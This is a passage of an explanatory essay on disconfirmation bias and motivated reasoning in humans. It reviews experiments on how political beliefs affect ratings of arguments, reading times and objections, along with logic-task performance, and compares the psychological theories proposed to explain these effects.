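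Taber and Lodge had at least tried to make their students care about accuracy by telling them to be fair and warning them that they would have to explain the issue to others. In reply to the objection, they agreed that strong accuracy motives would probably reduce the bias, but they were not at all confident that ordinary politics gives people stronger ones than their students had. This seems right for many situations, such as watching a campaign advertisement, when nobody asks people to set their feelings aside and they will rarely have to explain both sides to anyone.

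However, their experiments can't show how much the instructions helped, because every student received them. A comparison group without the instructions might have been far more biased or no different. The experiments also don't show how higher stakes, such as money for an accurate judgement, would affect the bias.

Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often people spend a long time scrutinising arguments they dislike, even if they accurately show what happens when people have to read one. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid most of these arguments, as Taber and Lodge's students tended to do when they could choose.

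### How does belief compare with argument quality?

Both early teams tried to make the two sides' arguments equally good. This makes bias easier to detect, but it doesn't show how large the bias is compared with the effect of good evidence. If readers slightly mark down an argument they dislike but heavily mark down a bad one, prior belief is a minor problem.

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments that Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, published in *Cognition*. Participants recruited online first said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. They then rated the quality of an argument about each claim. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim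 or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the main experiments, another 49 people compared the good and bad arguments side by side, to check that the good ones seemed better.

Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but in the first experiment, whether an argument agreed with their beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as whether it was good.

In the second experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann tested whether stating an opinion first had led people to think that their opinions were supposed to count. Half the participants rated the arguments before giving their beliefs, and the order made no noticeable difference. This is also reassuring about Taber and Lodge's experiments, where students always stated their attitudes before rating anything.

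The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some of its bad arguments were inconsistent, giving evidence on both sides of the question. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants rated the version that matched their own politics higher. Better evidence on one side could hardly explain this difference, because the evidence in the two versions was nearly identical.

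#### What "three times as large" depends on

The relative size of the effects of belief and argument quality depends on how far apart the beliefs are and how bad the bad arguments are. A further experiment by the same group illustrates this because it reports both effects in points on the rating scale. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings from 112 American participants, who gave their beliefs on a seven-point scale and rated arguments from 1 to 6.

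All the arguments were 75 words long, and the bad ones were inconsistent. For example, one argument for legal abortion included the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, between a claim that it is a safe procedure that protects lives and an appeal to women's bodily autonomy.

Participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each additional point of agreement with the conclusion raised the rating by 0.20. The highest belief rating is six points above the lowest, so readers at the two extremes would rate the same argument 1.2 points apart, nearly twice the effect of argument quality.

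Two readers who are one point apart in belief would differ by only 0.20, less than a third of the effect of quality (0.68). The two effects are equal when readers are 3.4 points apart (0.68 ÷ 0.20), so belief matters more than quality only when readers have clearly opposed views.

The size of the quality effect also depends on the type of bad argument. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated good arguments highest, then inconsistent ones, then arguments that relied on a well-known figure's endorsement. An experiment whose bad arguments were all appeals to authority would therefore show a larger quality effect, and belief would look less important by comparison. The same paper puts the belief effect in the group's original experiment at about 2.5 times the quality effect, somewhat less than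 the three times in Hedrih's account.

These experiments collected ratings but no reading times or objections, so they cannot show directly whether participants checked uncongenial arguments harder. If they had, they should have noticed contradictions more often in those arguments, and the ratings gap between good and inconsistent arguments should have been wider when the conclusion was uncongenial. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found no evidence of a wider gap (p = 0.55), though with 112 participants they could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the ratings look as if people judged quality in much the same way whether or not they agreed with the conclusion, then rated arguments they agreed with higher.

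### The average across many experiments

Ditto and colleagues combined the results of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. In these experiments, people evaluated information that was the same except for which political side it supported. For example, an experimenter might describe the same study to everyone but reverse its result for half of them.

The average correlation between how politically congenial information was and how favourably people evaluated it was 0.245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a moderate effect, equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the average ratings of congenial and uncongenial information. The two sets of ratings still overlap a great deal, so many people who dislike a piece of information will rate it higher than some people who like it.

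Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. Much of the criticism concerned this comparison. Critics questioned whether the experiments gave both sides an equal chance to show bias, and suggested that social psychologists were creating a false equivalence. Ditto and colleagues replied that the experiments covered a wide range of central political issues and had been chosen to give both sides similar reasons and opportunities to be biased. Even if the critics are right, their argument does not cast much doubt on the overall average.

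Another objection is that part of the average difference in ratings might be sensible updating, since a person who already has good evidence against a conclusion has some reason to distrust a new study that supports it. Ditto and colleagues said they had selected the experiments least open to this explanation. That may reduce the problem, but a difference in ratings alone does not show how much of it is reasonable.

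The meta-analysis gives the best single estimate of the size of the effect, 0.245, but it covers evaluations of information in general, not only of arguments. It does not measure scrutiny, so this figure is not the size of disconfirmation bias itself.

### How much evidence does each measure have?

The prior belief effect has by far the most support. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) lists studies by several separate teams that found it with everyday arguments, going back to Edwards and Smith. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe some of them. In one, by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, participants judged one-sentence arguments from an imaginary conversation, and eight philosophy experts set the standard for each argument's strength. Participants' own beliefs predicted their ratings better than the experts' standard did, and a later team found the same pattern.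 In another study, Wolfe and Kurby made some arguments bad by using premises irrelevant to their conclusions. Participants easily recognised these arguments, but their beliefs still affected their ratings.

The effect also appears outside the United States. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports two experiments with 840 British adults. Both people favourable to immigrants and people opposed to them rated arguments that matched their own view as stronger.

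Some of these recent studies come from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the 2024 *Cognition* paper by Deans-Browne and colleagues. The replication came from the same laboratory and closely resembles the paper's third experiment. The British poster also shares an author with that paper. But the older studies came from other teams and used different arguments, so the case for the prior belief effect does not depend on this one group.

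The reading-time evidence described so far comes from two teams and three samples of American undergraduates. The effect's direction is consistent, but its size depends heavily on the reader, and neither team ruled out familiarity as an explanation.

Two teams have also studied written objections, using three samples from the Michigan, Brown and second Stony Brook experiments. In all three, people mostly attacked conclusions they rejected. The evidence that people also produce more thoughts in total about arguments they dislike is less consistent, and repeated objections and bare statements of dislike probably inflate the difference.

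The three measures are also not independent within an experiment. In Michigan and in the second Stony Brook experiment, the same students supplied the ratings, reading times and objections for the same issues. If one side's arguments happened to be unfamiliar or oddly worded, this could have lowered the ratings, lengthened the reading times and prompted more objections. Separate samples that each gave only one measure would be stronger evidence, as would an experiment that varied how long people could spend on an argument and tested whether their ratings changed.

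## Why do people check unwelcome arguments harder?

An opponent of the death penalty who slows down over the argument about repeat crimes could have several reasons. She may want the conclusion to be false and look for a way to reject it. She may feel angry before she finishes the sentence. The argument may seem improbable to her, regardless of what she wants to be true, or it may only be less familiar than the ones she hears from her friends. Or she may be looking for a reply, as people often do when a stranger tries to persuade them.

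Psychologists have proposed an explanation based on each of these reasons. The explanations are hard to test separately using political arguments because the reasons usually occur together. Someone who opposes the death penalty generally wants it abolished, dislikes arguments for it, expects them to be wrong and has heard fewer of them. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from experiments on other topics, such as caffeine, medical tests and a history quiz, where researchers can sometimes vary what people want without changing what they already believe.

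### Wanting a particular conclusion

Kunda distinguished two goals people can have when they think about a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. She thought a directional goal affects reasoning in the following steps.

1. A person who wants a conclusion to be true feels that she needs a justification for it that would convince a neutral observer.
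2. She searches her memory for beliefs and rules of inference that could support the conclusion, and may combine them into new beliefs.
3. If she finds enough support, she accepts the conclusion. She thinks that she has been objective, because she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows.
4. If she can't find enough, she has to give the conclusion up.

People's wishes can shift their beliefs only as far as they can justify the change. In an experiment by Kunda and William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on sample questions from a history quiz. Some expected him to be their partner in the quiz and others their opponent. Those who expected to play against him, and so presumably hoped that he was bad at history, rated his ability lower. They still rated him above average, since a perfect score was hard to ignore. They could justify the lower rating because,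 compared with the people who expected him as a partner, they thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck played a bigger part in it.

Kunda interpreted the 1979 capital punishment experiment in the same way, since students resisted an unwelcome result only after they had read the study's methods and criticisms of it. In her view, people refute undesirable evidence if they can and otherwise believe it.

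These steps don't yet explain why an unwelcome argument should take longer to read. In the strongest form of the account, people search equally hard for support whichever argument they read. But Kunda also suggested that a motivated person may ask one hostile question after another, such as whether the method is faulty, the researcher is incompetent or the results are weak, until some answer lets her keep the conclusion she wants. She would not need to ask such questions of a welcome argument, which already justifies that conclusion. This version predicts longer reading times and more objections for unwelcome arguments. It also predicts that she will stop searching once she finds an objection that satisfies her.

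The goal need not be conscious. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Kahan discusses students whose wish for solidarity with their own colleges affected what they saw. They didn't know the wish was affecting them, and they didn't treat it as a reason for seeing events one way or another. Kahan also warns that calling reasoning "motivated" describes it but does not explain it. An explanation has to name the need behind the reasoning and the mechanism by which that need affects it. In the death-penalty case, the need might be loyalty to a political group, a wish to seem well informed or horror at executions, and it could vary by person and issue. Kunda's steps provide a mechanism, but she counts any wish about the outcome as a motive, so her account does not settle which wishes matter.

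### Thinking for longer about bad news

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez argued in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) that people have no reason to think hard about welcome information, so they accept it more or less at face value. On this view, people look more closely at unwelcome information and tend to find other explanations for it, so they need more evidence to accept a conclusion they dislike. Renner, a psychologist who studied reactions to health feedback, contrasts this "quantity of processing" view with the more usual idea that people mould information to fit a need to feel good about themselves. In the quantity of processing view, people think about good and bad news in the same way, but think more about bad news.

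In one experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over as many cards of information about him as they wanted. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted on the blog Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept looking for something that would let them say something nice about him, while people who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day."

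The other two experiments used a medical test. Ditto and Lopez told students about a fictitious enzyme deficiency and had them test their own saliva with a strip of paper. They told some students that the strip would change colour if they had the deficiency, and others that it would change colour if they were healthy. The strip never changed, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

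The students with bad news took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual recent events that might have affected the result.

This experiment shows uneven checking more directly than most experiments on arguments do. The bad news was assigned at random, so the two groups should not have differed in what they believed beforehand. The experiment also recorded what people did, such as waiting and retesting, which is harder to dismiss than a list of thoughts written afterwards. Two earlier experiments with the same kind of test, which Kunda reviews, had found only that people diagnosed with a deficiency rated it less serious and the test less accurate, and those ratings could not show whether people had looked any harder.

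If people think more about unwelcome information, they should also be better at judging its quality. Ditto and colleagues tested this prediction in *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998). People with a bad medical result considered how likely it was that something other than illness had produced it, while people with a good result paid little attention to the equivalent information. In a related experiment, the difference in sensitivity disappeared when participants had to do a second mental task at the same time. This suggests that judging the quality of information takes effort, and that people make the effort mainly when they dislike the conclusion.

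The quantity of processing view predicts, somewhat surprisingly, that opponents of the death penalty will be better than its supporters at telling a good argument for it from a bad one. Their extra attention should lead them to rate the bad argument very low, but a strong one should hold up. A reader who follows Kunda's steps would care less about the difference, because she is looking for an objection that serves her purpose. She would notice the argument's strength mostly when she couldn't find an objection.

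### A feeling that comes before reasoning

Milton Lodge and Charles Taber argue that people react to an argument with feeling before they think about it consciously, and that the feeling affects which thoughts come to mind next. They use the term "hot cognition" for the idea that people store a feeling with each political concept they have evaluated before, so that reading "death penalty" automatically brings back a positive or negative feeling within a fraction of a second. On this account, an opponent of the death penalty already feels hostile when she begins to consider the argument about repeat crimes, and objections come to mind more easily than points in its favour.

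In *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues* (2005), Lodge and Taber tested how quickly such feelings arise. Participants briefly saw the name of a politician, group or issue, then classified a word with an obviously good or bad meaning as positive or negative. They were quicker when their feeling about the name matched the meaning of the word, so someone who disliked a politician recognised a bad word faster after seeing that politician's name. The effect was clearest for people with strong attitudes, and it occurred too quickly for them to have thought their opinion through.

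This account could explain why instructions to be fair did not remove the bias among Taber and Lodge's students. People can set aside a feeling they notice, but they can hardly correct for one that has already influenced which objections occurred to them. The word experiment is evidence only that the feeling comes quickly, not that it makes anyone read an argument for longer.

Better evidence that feeling helps cause motivated thinking comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when, for example, they have acted against their own views. People who freely agree to argue for a position they reject often move somewhat towards it afterwards. Kunda describes a study by Joel Cooper, Mark Zanna and Peter Taves in which people who had taken a tranquilliser did not change their attitudes in this way. In another study, people who could blame their agitation on something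 else, such as a pill, changed their attitudes less. So the change seems to require bodily arousal that people take as a reaction to what they have done.

These experiments studied people justifying their own conduct, which is usually a more intense experience than reading an argument for the other side. Kunda also doubted that arousal is always necessary. Someone who has just learned that she has a fatal disease can know she has reason to worry without feeling her heart race. Kunda saw arousal as one of several signals that can start a search for reasons to reject a conclusion.

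### Surprise and familiarity

People might also check uncongenial arguments harder because they expect to find mistakes in them, even if they have no particular desire or feeling about the conclusion. A customer whose bank statement shows an extra £10,000 will probably look at it again, although the news is welcome, because the figure conflicts with what she knows about her finances and so suggests a mistake. Similarly, a person who is confident that the death penalty does not prevent murder may look harder at an argument that it does, because she thinks the argument probably contains an error. She may or may not be right to do so.

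Kunda recounts that in the 1970s, critics challenged nearly all research on motivated reasoning by arguing that people who seemed to believe what suited them might only be drawing the conclusions that were most plausible given their earlier beliefs. She replied that some experiments rule out this interpretation, and that a single motivational process now explains many results that would otherwise each need a separate assumption about prior beliefs.

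Kunda did not deny that surprise has its own effect. In her experiment with Sherman, readers examined the implausible claim that caffeine may be healthy about as critically as others examined threatening evidence. She also cites work by Steven Neuberg and Susan Fiske on forming impressions of others. People paid extra attention to information that contradicted their expectations about someone, and the increase was about as large as when their own reward depended on that person.

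Familiarity is an even simpler explanation of the longer reading times, but by itself it does not predict more objections. Explaining the thought lists this way also requires assuming that people write more about ideas that are new to them.

### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. A listener who believed every argument would be easy to deceive, so listeners benefit from checking what they are told. A speaker who wants to convince someone gains much less from looking for flaws in his own case, especially if the listener will point them out anyway. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be strict with other people's arguments and lax with their own.

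This doesn't immediately explain disconfirmation bias, because in the experiments both the congenial and the uncongenial arguments come from other people. If readers were strict with everyone else's arguments, they would check both. The theory also has to assume that people check an argument more carefully when accepting it would mean changing their minds. They risk little by accepting an argument for something they already believe. Mercier and Sperber also suggest that participants who already have an opinion read mainly to prepare a defence of it, so they are lax in the way people are when producing their own arguments.

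If this is right, people should raise many objections to arguments they dislike without checking the objections very carefully. The students at Brown who repeated their objections fit this description quite well, since someone preparing to argue has little reason to remove duplicates.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested whether people are lax with their own arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments for other answers, supposedly written by other people, but the experimenters had secretly swapped in one of the participant's own. Among participants who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in the other.

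### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts on the measures Edwards and Smith used, and adds a prediction that would help distinguish each account from the rest. Directional goals have two rows because the strongest version differs so much from the one in which people ask a series of hostile questions.

| Account | Time on uncongenial argument | Number of thoughts about it | Direction of thoughts | Distinctive prediction |
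|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional goal, strongest form | Same as for congenial | Same | Towards the wanted conclusion | No difference in effort |
| Directional goal, repeated questions | Longer | More | Mostly objections | Checking stops at the first satisfying objection |
| Quantity of processing | Longer | More | Depends on how good the argument is | Readers distinguish good from bad better among uncongenial arguments |
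| Hot cognition | Longer if feelings are strong | More if feelings are strong | Mostly objections | Little bias in people who have an opinion but no feeling about it |
| Surprise | Longer if the conclusion is unexpected | More | Mostly objections | People also check welcome conclusions that surprise them |
| Familiarity | Longer if the argument is new | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No difference in time if both sides are equally familiar |
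| Reasoning for argument | Longer if someone else wrote it | More | Mostly objections, good or bad | People reject their own argument when they think it is someone else's |

Most of the accounts in the table predict roughly what experimenters have found, so longer reading times and longer thought lists can't show which of them is right. The exception is the strongest form of the directional account, which the Brown results count against.

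### Which experiments separate the accounts?

#### Wishes and surprise

To show that a wish matters in itself, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing what they expect. The history quiz did this well. Participants were randomly assigned to have the man as an opponent, and learning this gave them no information about how much history he knew, so surprise and familiarity can't explain why the ratings differed. But the participants were judging a person's ability, and the experiment did not measure how long they looked for reasons.

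Kunda's caffeine experiments come closer to testing how people evaluate arguments. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found an article about its risks to women less convincing than women who consumed little did. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. If heavy consumers doubted the article only because it contradicted their beliefs about caffeine, men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too, unless their beliefs were different. Kunda did not assign the women's caffeine intake, so a difference in beliefs is still possible, but it would have to affect only women and matter only when the risk was serious.

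Her experiment with Sherman looked at how people reach such a judgement. Participants read a detailed study in which caffeine either sped up a serious disease or slowed it down. The finding was unwelcome to heavy consumers if caffeine made the disease worse, and to light consumers if caffeine helped. In both cases, the people with unwelcome news listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated its parts as less sound, from the size of the sample to the prestige of the research institution. Even so, they distinguished the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, as the other readers did.

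Unlike the history quiz, the enzyme test measured checking directly but did not rule out surprise. Kunda pointed out that college students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so those in the two earlier experiments of this kind may have inferred that a test showing a deficiency was faulty. The same objection applies to the waiting times, because students who expected to be healthy, and who thought a healthy result would change the strip's colour, had a reason to wait for the change. If people who already suspected they were ill kept retesting after a bad result, surprise would be a poor explanation.

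Wishes and surprise can both play a part, since people seem able to scrutinise a threatening claim that isn't especially implausible, as well as an implausible claim that isn't threatening. Kunda suggested that giving up a long-held belief may be unpleasant in itself, which would make apparently neutral expectations partly wishes. If so, it may be impossible to separate the two explanations completely for an issue like abortion, on which many people have held the same view for years.

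#### More thought or hostile thought

The evidence is mixed on whether people think more about unwelcome arguments or only think against them. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and others found that when a proposal such as higher tuition fees would affect students personally, strong arguments for it persuaded them more, and weak arguments less, than when it would not affect them. This looks like careful and fairly objective thinking about an unwelcome proposal. But, as Kunda objected, the experiments compared more involved students with less involved ones, not people who wanted opposite conclusions. Involved students could have recognised a strong argument and still rated it lower than supporters of the proposal would have.

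Kunda also describes a study by Beth Howard-Pitney and colleagues that presented arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. People who considered the issue important thought more about the arguments on both sides, and a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing side's arguments was unfavourable. This suggests that people can think harder about arguments and be more hostile to opposing ones at the same time, though these people also had more extreme opinions than the rest, which might explain the hostility.

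Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues did not find that people are better at telling good arguments from inconsistent ones when they dislike the conclusion, which is also a problem for the quantity of processing view. Their sample was too small to refute the view, but the result does not support the idea that Ditto and colleagues' findings on medical results extend to political arguments.

#### Feelings and other people's arguments

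The best evidence for hot cognition in the evaluation of arguments is the Brown experiment, in which students with strong feelings raised more objections to the uncongenial argument than students with similar views but weak feelings. An account based only on beliefs has difficulty explaining this difference. One possible reply is that people with strong feelings are more certain, so an opposing argument surprises them more. The experiment can't rule this out, because Edwards and Smith did not assign the feelings and a factual test does not measure certainty. An experimenter could test the reply by giving some readers a calming drug beforehand, as in the research on dissonance, and seeing whether they raised fewer objections.

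The experiment on people's own arguments separates an argument's content from its author, which nearly always go together. Participants were judging their own words, so neither poor wording nor unfamiliarity can explain why they rejected them. However, the trick worked only if participants also believed they had given a different answer, so the argument seemed to them both someone else's and wrong. Part of the strictness that Trouche and colleagues observed could therefore be ordinary disconfirmation bias, which the other accounts also explain. A cleaner comparison would use an argument for an answer the participant accepts, and attribute it sometimes to the participant and sometimes to a stranger.

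#### One mechanism or several

People may check unwelcome arguments harder for more than one reason. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, try to explain confirmation bias, motivated reasoning, emotional reasoning and ideological reasoning by one process. They describe the mind as a network of connected beliefs, goals and feelings that settles into whichever arrangement fits together best. This process is usually useful, but it goes wrong if one element gets too much weight. That element could be a strong wish, a strong feeling or a confident belief, any of which might make an unwelcome argument fit badly. However, a framework that allows for so many causes is hard to refute with any one experiment, and it gives no estimate of how much each contributes when someone reads about the death penalty.

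Studying people whose wishes conflict with their beliefs would be a better test. Suppose someone believes that a new prison will raise crime in her town but hopes that it won't, because her brother has applied for a job there. An argument that the prison won't raise crime would contradict her belief but support her hope. If people check arguments harder because they are surprised by them, she should read this one slowly and look for flaws. If they check harder because the conclusion is unwelcome, she should accept this one fairly quickly and look harder for flaws in an argument that the prison will raise crime.

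## Does the extra checking find real errors?

Reading an unwelcome argument slowly and listing five objections to it improves someone's judgement only if some of the objections are good. The thought lists from Michigan and Brown don't show whether the students' objections were good, because nobody graded them and some students listed the same one twice.

To find out whether scrutiny uncovers real errors, researchers need arguments whose quality they can judge without relying on anyone's opinion of the conclusion. This is difficult with arguments about the death penalty but easy with logic problems, so most of the evidence comes from logic problems.

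### Discrimination and acceptance

Disliking a conclusion could change how well a reader tells sound arguments from unsound ones (discrimination) or how readily she accepts any argument, sound or not (acceptance).

Suppose a reader sees 20 arguments for a view she holds, ten sound and ten flawed, and accepts eight of the sound ones and four of the flawed ones. She then reads 20 arguments against her view, also half sound and half flawed. The table shows two ways her judgement might change.

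| | Sound arguments accepted (of 10) | Flawed arguments accepted (of 10) | Difference | Mistakes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments she likes | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Arguments she dislikes, if she is only stricter | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Arguments she dislikes, if she finds more real errors | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Either way, she accepts only two flawed arguments she dislikes, compared with four she likes. If she has only become stricter, she also rejects two more sound arguments and so makes as many mistakes as before. An experimenter who looked only at the flawed arguments would miss this and conclude that dislike had sharpened her judgement. A test of whether extra checking helps therefore has to include sound arguments too.

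### Looking for evidence that could refute a rule

The Wason selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s, tests whether people look for evidence against a claim. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

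The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule concerns only vowels. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows both vowels and consonants to have even numbers. Only about 20% of people typically solve the task. The most common mistakes are to turn over the 4 and to leave out the 7.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, predicted that people who wanted a rule to be false would look for exceptions to it and so choose the card that others neglect. A questionnaire classified 44 Cornell undergraduates as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then tested one of two rules about a group of monks and rabbis, either that everyone low in emotional lability had died early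 or that everyone high in it had.

The four cards stood for four men and were labelled low lability, high lability, early death and late death. Students had to choose two. Dawson and colleagues assigned the rules at random, so some students tested a rule that implied people like them would die early.

Of the 24 students in this position, 46% chose the right two cards, compared with 10% of the 20 students whose rule concerned the other type of person. Nearly everyone chose the card for the type of person named in the rule. The groups differed in whether they also chose the card for the man who had died late, which would refute the rule if he turned out to be of that type.

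In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as that all women are bad drivers, and could choose as many cards as they liked. Of those testing a negative stereotype about a group they belonged to, 52% solved the task, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because only 14% of those testing a positive stereotype about their own group solved the task, and they presumably knew the stereotype just as well.

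These differences are large, but the samples were small. The 10% in the first experiment was two students. The effect also seems larger than that of telling people to falsify the rule. Dawson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which such instructions usually produced modest gains. The best result, about 35%, came from combining the instructions with a reason for suspicion, such as a disreputable drug company making a claim about its own product.

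However, the Wason task suits a hostile reader unusually well. The right strategy is to look for counterexamples, which someone who dislikes the rule wants to do anyway. She also has no chance to reject a sound argument, because the task ends when she has chosen her cards. A student who feared an early death might have turned over the right card, found nothing wrong and still refused to believe the rule. Dawson and colleagues say that in their other experiments, reluctant people did accept a claim after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid.

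They thought that reactions such as "this can't be right" led threatened students to the right card. They did not claim that these students had become better at logic, or suggest that the advantage would carry over to the version with letters and numbers. It may not carry over fully to politics either. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* describes a version of the task with claims about the 2012 US presidential election, where the results depended in a complicated way on people's ideology, which candidate the claim favoured and whether they did the task before or after the vote.

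### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In the experiments reported in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, some participants unknowingly judged their own arguments. Each problem was a syllogism with five possible answers, one of them valid, so an argument could support a right answer or a wrong one. Participants could therefore make both kinds of mistake, rejecting a good argument or accepting a bad one.

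As the previous section described, participants who did not notice the switch rejected more than half of their own arguments. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often than their arguments for the valid answer. The rates were 66% and 41% in the first experiment, and 69% and 43% in the second.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were when they produced the arguments. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. Among those who later missed the switch, 24% gave up a valid answer at this stage and 20% gave up an invalid one, so writing an argument did not noticeably help them tell their good answers from their bad ones. Judging the same arguments as a stranger's did help, and the proportion with a valid answer rose from 43% to 64%.

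This is evidence that suspicion can help people tell good arguments from bad ones, as well as making them accept fewer arguments. One reason for caution is that Trouche and colleagues left out everyone who said they had noticed the switch, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second. People who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice. Discover's article of the same title therefore suggested that some of the remaining participants might not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. If so, they may have judged better the second time partly because they looked more closely at a problem they had rushed.

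The other reason is that participants were told they had given a different answer from their real one. When someone's real answer was wrong, Trouche and colleagues replaced it with the correct answer. A participant evaluating her own bad argument therefore saw that answer labelled as hers, and might have recognised that it was correct without finding anything wrong with the argument. Participants whose real answer was right saw a common wrong answer labelled as theirs, which could have led some of them to reject a valid argument.

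People rejected more than 40% of their own valid arguments. Being stricter helped them reject bad arguments, but it also led them to reject good ones.

### Political syllogisms

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) tested reasoning about contested public issues, which neither the monks nor the five-answer problems involved. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, they gave participants logically valid and invalid arguments with political conclusions. They told participants to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

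In one example, a judge named Wilson believes people have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She also believes a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end its life. The argument is invalid because her first belief implies nothing about living things that are persons. An opponent of abortion might accept her conclusion without noticing the flaw, while a supporter of abortion rights might look for one.

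In Gampa and colleagues' first study, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 syllogisms and got 73% of them right. Conservatives and liberals each accepted arguments with conclusions from their own side more often than the other group did. The odds ratio for this shift was 1.49, where 1 would mean no effect. The shift was practically the same for valid and invalid arguments, with an odds ratio of 0.99 for the difference between the two.

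Gampa and colleagues nonetheless emphasise that liberals were better at identifying flawed conservative arguments, and conservatives at identifying flawed liberal ones. This is true, but it mostly restates the shift in acceptance. A person who rejects more conservative arguments of every kind will catch more of the flawed ones and wrongly reject more of the valid ones. The odds ratio for acceptance was 1.49. An analysis of accuracy counts the same shift once in each direction, so the shift alone would give an odds ratio of about 1.49 squared, or 2.22. The observed ratio was 2.20.

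They repeated the study with 1,489 visitors to another website, and then with a nationally representative sample of 1,109 American liberals and conservatives. Political views affected acceptance again, though less strongly in the representative sample, where the effect appeared only for conservative conclusions. The effect did not depend on whether the argument was valid in either study. But participants judged only 53% and 56% of the arguments correctly, respectively, when guessing would give 50%. When people can barely tell valid arguments from invalid ones, it is hard to detect whether their beliefs make them better or worse at it, so the first study is the best test of the three.

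#### Replications

Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, found the same general pattern in three samples of Americans. They used a nonsense word to link the two premises of each argument. For example, one argument was that all abortions are mibs and all mibs are a personal choice, so all abortions are a personal choice. Nobody has an opinion about mibs, so it is harder to reject the argument on the grounds that a premise seems false.

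The table shows how often participants at the two political extremes accepted the arguments in the third and largest sample (439 people). The figures are calculated from the accuracy rates that Keller and colleagues report.

| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal participants, liberal conclusions | 87% | 60% | 27 |
| Very liberal participants, conservative conclusions | 74% | 48% | 26 |
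| Very conservative participants, conservative conclusions | 91% | 60% | 31 |
| Very conservative participants, liberal conclusions | 74% | 41% | 33 |

Both groups accepted fewer arguments when they disliked the conclusion, but the gap between how often they accepted valid and invalid arguments hardly changed. The groups had only about 40 people each, and the result was a little less clear in the previous sample. There, very liberal participants accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 37 points when the conclusion was conservative, compared with 26 points when it was liberal. Very conservative participants in that sample were hardly any better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was liberal than when it was conservative.

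Keller and colleagues also summarise replications by other teams, including one by Aspernäs and colleagues in a representative Swedish sample. In another, by Calvillo and colleagues, people who tended to reflect before answering did better overall, but political views affected them about as much as they affected everyone else.

Paying for correct answers did not remove the effect either. In their third study, Keller and colleagues offered half the participants ten cents for each correct answer, enough to nearly double their pay. These participants got 16.3 of the 24 syllogisms right, compared with 15.8 for the others, not a significant difference, and their politics affected their answers just as much. This counts somewhat against Druckman's suggestion that people would be less biased if they had more reason to be accurate, though nobody could earn more than $2.40 extra. The bonus also did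 not improve answers on neutral topics, so perhaps many participants were already trying and didn't know how to do better.

### Does belief change discrimination or only acceptance?

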